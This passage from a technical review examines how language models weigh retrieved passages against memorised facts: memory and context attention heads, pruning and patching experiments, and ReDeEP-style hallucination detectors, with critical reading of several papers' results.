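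Jin and colleagues called the heads that support the internal answer *memory heads* and those that support the passage's answer *context heads*. Both kinds are in the middle-to-late layers. To find context heads, they swapped one head's output for its output on a prompt where an unknown-word marker replaced the false capital. They kept every other head's output unchanged and measured how the gap between the two answers changed.

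Next they *pruned* one kind of head by setting its output to zero. The table gives the percentage of answers that came from memory, then the percentage that came from the passage.

| Model | Unchanged | Context heads pruned | Memory heads pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 / 40.8 | 97.9 / 0.6 | 27.5 / 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 / 62.5 | 93.3 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 99.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 46.3 / 53.7 | 98.1 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 97.4 |

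Attention heads chosen using facts about capital cities also worked for other kinds of facts. Pruning the context heads raised the share of questions about official languages that LLaMA-2-7B answered from memory from 18.8% to 73.7%. On Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages in the prompt, pruning raised the share of correct answers by an average of 6.2%.

This is strong evidence that a limited set of heads can control which source a model follows, but weaker evidence that this is their only function. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have other functions, and they did not measure how pruning affects the model's other abilities.

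### Heads that support both answers

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found attention heads that contribute to the passage's answer and the model's internal answer at the same time. They call this superposition and argue that ordinary training encourages it. According to Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, that research also found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

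A head could support both answers if it attends to "Australia" in the passage and that token's hidden state contains both "Canberra" from the text and "Sydney" from the model's weights. A small change in the prompt could then alter which city dominates the head's output, even if the head still attends to the same token.

Role-switching is compatible with the pruning results, because Jin and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect over many prompts. A head that usually supports the passage could still support memory on some of them. But role-switching makes the labels less useful for explaining a single answer. The effects of changing several heads also don't simply add up, because changing one head alters the input to heads in later layers. Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, therefore runs the model twice. It saves the chosen heads' outputs in the first run and uses scaled copies of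 them in the second.

### Conflicts without a passage

A model can also learn contradictory facts in training. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts by training four models on invented biographies. For each of 1,000 people, the training text contained two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as the person's university. They trained a second version of each model on only one biography per person. They then prompted the models for the disputed fact without supplying any passage.

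They replaced the attention output at the last position with the output from the sister model and counted how often the answer flipped to the other fact. They repeated the experiment with real facts, again training on contradictory texts. The table gives the most influential layer (counting from 0) and the percentage of answers that flipped.

| Model | Last layer | Invented people: layer, flips | Real facts: layer, flips |
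|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 47 | 44, 21.4% | 46, 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 14, 61.9% | 14, 42.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 31 | 28, 66.5% | 28, 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35 | 35, 58.6% | 33, 27.4% |

The most influential attention layers are near the end in every model, even with no retrieved text. Late influence is therefore not specific to merging a passage with the model's own knowledge. Late layers may be the easiest place to change an answer because few blocks remain after them to counteract the patch.

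In GPT-2 XL, the uncertainty of the logit lens predictions fell at the same rate in both versions until layer 40, then rose only in the version with conflicting facts. Pham and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises in the last layers, but it could also start earlier and only become readable through the logit lens there.

Changing 30 selected heads spread over several layers worked better than changing one whole layer. Using JuICE to amplify the heads that supported the other fact flipped 84% to 99% of answers about invented people. Each model had 5 to 27 heads that mattered in at least half of the conflicts. Patching only those heads flipped at most 29.3% of answers about real facts, and 2.8% in GPT-2 XL. This fits heads switching roles better than a fixed group of heads resolving every conflict. The study did not include interventions on feed-forward blocks, so it cannot show whether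 these blocks matter as much as attention.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared the logit-lens probabilities of the passage's answer and the remembered answer when the two conflicted, using models from four families. The probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which is consistent with the location of the memory and context heads. However, they were measured at the last position, so the comparison would miss any earlier suppression of recall at the entity's tokens.

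### Late feed-forward blocks and hallucination

A *hallucination* in retrieval-augmented generation is a statement that the retrieved text contradicts or doesn't support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from *LFD*, studied hallucinations that occur even when the passages are accurate and relevant. It concluded that these occur when late feed-forward blocks add too much internal knowledge and the model loses information that its attention heads had found. The main experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat and RAGTruth, a collection of answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions of data in which people had marked the hallucinations.

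Their *external context score* starts with the 10% of passage tokens that a head attends to most. It averages the final hidden states of these tokens and compares the average with the final hidden state at the current position:

$$E^{l,h} = \cos\big(\bar h^{L}_{\text{attended}},\; h^{L}_{\text{current}}\big)$$

The *parametric knowledge score* is the JSD between the logit-lens readings before and after a feed-forward block, much like the internal knowledge score in *LFD*. Both scores are averages over the response.

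The context score was higher for truthful responses in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that models use the passage less when they hallucinate. But a difference in 98% of heads looks more like a property of the whole output than of particular heads. The formula uses final hidden states for every head, so a head's layer affects only which passage tokens are chosen. If the final state for a hallucinated word is less similar to the passage overall, almost every head will score lower, including heads that play no part in the answer.

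The difference was largest in *copying heads*, which tend to raise the score of whichever token they attend to. Sun and colleagues identified these heads from the weights alone. They multiplied the input embeddings, the head's value and output weights, and the model's output matrix to get a table of how attending to each token changes every token's score. In a copying head, attending to "Canberra" mostly raises the score of "Canberra". A head's copying tendency correlated moderately (0.41) with the difference in its context score.

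GPT-4o judged that the most-attended stretch of the passage was relevant to the error in 77.5% of hallucinated cases. Sun and colleagues infer that the model usually attends to the right text and then loses the information. They don't give the corresponding figure for truthful responses. If it were also about 77%, attention to the right text would not help explain why some responses go wrong.

The feed-forward score was higher for hallucinated responses, especially in late layers. This is the evidence that feed-forward blocks add too much internal knowledge, but the score may partly measure how uncertain a prediction is. Suppose a late block raises the logit of "Canberra" by one point relative to "Sydney". If the two cities were equally likely before, the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and the JSD is about 0.029. If "Canberra" was already at 0.95, the same increase raises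 it to 0.98, and the JSD is about 0.004.

One of their results fits this reading. The feed-forward scores were lower for truthful responses to questions that the model could also answer without the passages. If the score measured how much internal knowledge a block adds, one might expect it to be high for these questions. Sun and colleagues take the low scores as support for their view that too much internal knowledge causes hallucination. They ran the model without passages only for questions it had answered truthfully, so they could not check whether the hallucinated statements matched what it would have generated without passages.

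### What the interventions test

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random numbers. Separately, they multiplied the outputs of five late feed-forward blocks by ten. Both changes reduced the likelihood of truthful responses more than the same changes to other heads in the same layers or to neighbouring feed-forward blocks did.

These comparisons show that the selected components matter for truthful responses, but not that they cause hallucinations. A large disturbance can make any correct text less likely without making the model's internal answer more likely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites both of ReDeEP's explanations as causally validated, which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports.

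A second, more relevant intervention amplifies the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward blocks when a token's hallucination score exceeds a threshold. On RAGTruth, the researchers multiplied the heads' outputs by 5 and the feed-forward outputs by 0.2. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than the unmodified model's. But the method changes both the heads and the feed-forward blocks at once, so the improvement could come entirely from the heads.

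Removing late feed-forward blocks hardly affected the answer in GPT-2 XL, which also counts against a general rule. Prompt order may explain part of the difference. Jin and colleagues put the false statement before the question, whereas in ReDeEP's notation the question comes first. With the question first, the passage cannot suppress recall at the question's tokens, which may leave more conflict for later layers. Testing both orders in one model, with the late feed-forward blocks removed instead of amplified, would show whether prompt order matters.

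### How well the scores detect hallucinations

ReDeEP combines the two scores into one number. The table shows the AUC, in per cent, of its token-level version on RAGTruth, using each score alone and both together.

| Model | Context score | Feed-forward score | Both | Best competing method | Feed-forward blocks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.34 | 69.50 | 73.25 | 72.90 | 10 of 32 |
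| Llama-2-13B | 80.40 | 72.14 | 81.81 | 80.89 | 17 of 40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.36 | 61.02 | 75.22 | 70.92 | 30 of 32 |

ReDeEP detects hallucinations better than its competitors here, by 0.4 to 4.3 points. Most of the signal comes from the context score, and adding the feed-forward score raises the AUC by only 0.9 to 1.9 points. The Llama-3-8B version uses 30 of the 32 feed-forward blocks, so its success is not evidence that the last few layers are special.

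A second version compares whole chunks of text. A head's attention selects a passage chunk, and a separate embedding model measures how similar that chunk is to the response. This version's largest lead was on Dolly, another set of answers with accurate passages, where it reached 84.20 with Llama-2-13B against 72.14 for the best competitor. It relies partly on text similarity, which would help to catch unsupported statements whatever their cause.

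### Later tests of the same signals

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated both scores in Qwen3-0.6b, which has 28 layers. They used questions about companies' financial reports and trained a classifier on 7,799 sentences from the answers. The late feed-forward blocks again had higher scores for hallucinated text. The link between copying heads and the context score did not reappear, so it may not extend beyond the Llama models.

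The classifier also worked on answers from a different model, GPT-4.1 mini. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 75.36, close to the 76.92 that GPT-5 achieved as a judge. The classifier caught 78 of 83 hallucinated answers and raised 46 false alarms, while GPT-5 caught 55 and raised 5 false alarms.

This success is the clearest reason to separate detecting a hallucination from explaining it. Qwen3-0.6b processed the answer only after GPT-4.1 mini had generated it, so its feed-forward blocks cannot have caused any error in it. Its internal states responded to something in the text, perhaps a poor match with the passage or an unexpected word. Tan and colleagues argue that any model's internal signals can show whether an answer relies on its passage. That may be enough for a detector, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1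 mini made the error.

The feed-forward score can also predict errors when the model answers without a passage. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used it to predict whether six models had answered TriviaQA questions correctly, with AUCs of 71.5% to 76.8%, but on MMLU it did little better than chance. In examples with passages, the feed-forward score was higher in later layers, while the context score was almost the same in every layer. They infer that attention to the passage is spread throughout the network. However, much of the context score's uniformity may come from its formula, which compares final hidden states at every layer.

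In 2026, *FACTUM* tested how well ReDeEP's scores detect false citations in long reports that Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote from up to 15 documents. Across three kinds of classifier, AUC ranged from 58.8% to 66.8% for the smaller model and from 53.6% to 61.3% for the larger one. For the larger model, a simple measure based on the probability the model assigned to its own text did better, at 67.0%. This result supports the idea that uncertainty explains part of the signal, though the same measure was close to chance for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth.

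The comparison may understate ReDeEP's performance. *FACTUM* criticises the context score for covering the whole prompt, including instructions and the first token, whereas ReDeEP's formula covers only the retrieved text. If the reimplementation followed *FACTUM*'s description, it tested a weaker score than the original.

*FACTUM* also measured the length of each feed-forward update and found that correct citations had longer updates than false ones in both models. We would expect the opposite if strong feed-forward activity were generally harmful. But the two measurements differ, since a long update need not change the predicted word. *FACTUM*'s task was also to predict a source number, and a model can state a fact correctly but cite the wrong document for it.

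### Conditions that favour the passage

Whether a model follows a passage depends heavily on the prompt and the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on 47,299 false statements about capitals, along with five other kinds of fact. Larger models gave more answers from memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 over all the facts, partly because small models know less. Even without a conflicting passage, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so when they follow the passage on those questions, it doesn't show how they weigh a passage against memory.

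Seventeen of the 31 models also answered from memory more often for frequently mentioned countries, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, reduced answers from memory by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised them by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. Replacing the usual question with "Of course, the capital of … is" changed the share of memory answers in Qwen3-14B by 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80). Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of passage answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same text reduced that share by more than 25 points.

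A longer passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models answer from the passage more often. But in LLaMA-2-7B, which was not among those models, answers from memory rose from 46.3% to 95.5% when Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the false statements as short documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* suggests that coherence matters more than length. It cites earlier research in which models often rejected passages with a swapped name but accepted about 96% of fluent passages written to support a false claim.

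The same paper tested five recent models on 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single false sentence 99.1% of the time when the sentence came before the question, and 85.1% of the time when it came after the model had given its own answer. How well known a fact was had the largest effect on Llama 4 Maverick. After giving its own answer, that model followed the false sentence in 84.6% of cases for the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 53.8% for the most-viewed ones.

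Page views are an indirect measure of how certain a model's memory is. The prompt also already contains the model's earlier answer, so the false sentence contradicts that answer as well as the trained weights. Llama's decline was smaller without the earlier answer, from 94.7% to 72.0%, which suggests that committing to an answer adds to the effect of memory.

Instructions could reverse the outcome. The five models followed the document almost every time when told to use only the document, but in 6% to 71% of cases when told to use their own knowledge. Because the weights were the same in both conditions, any explanation of how late heads or feed-forward blocks settle a conflict must also cover how the instruction changes what those components do. Measuring the same heads under both instructions, with the passage and question unchanged, would show whether the model switches to different heads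 or the same heads begin to support the other answer.
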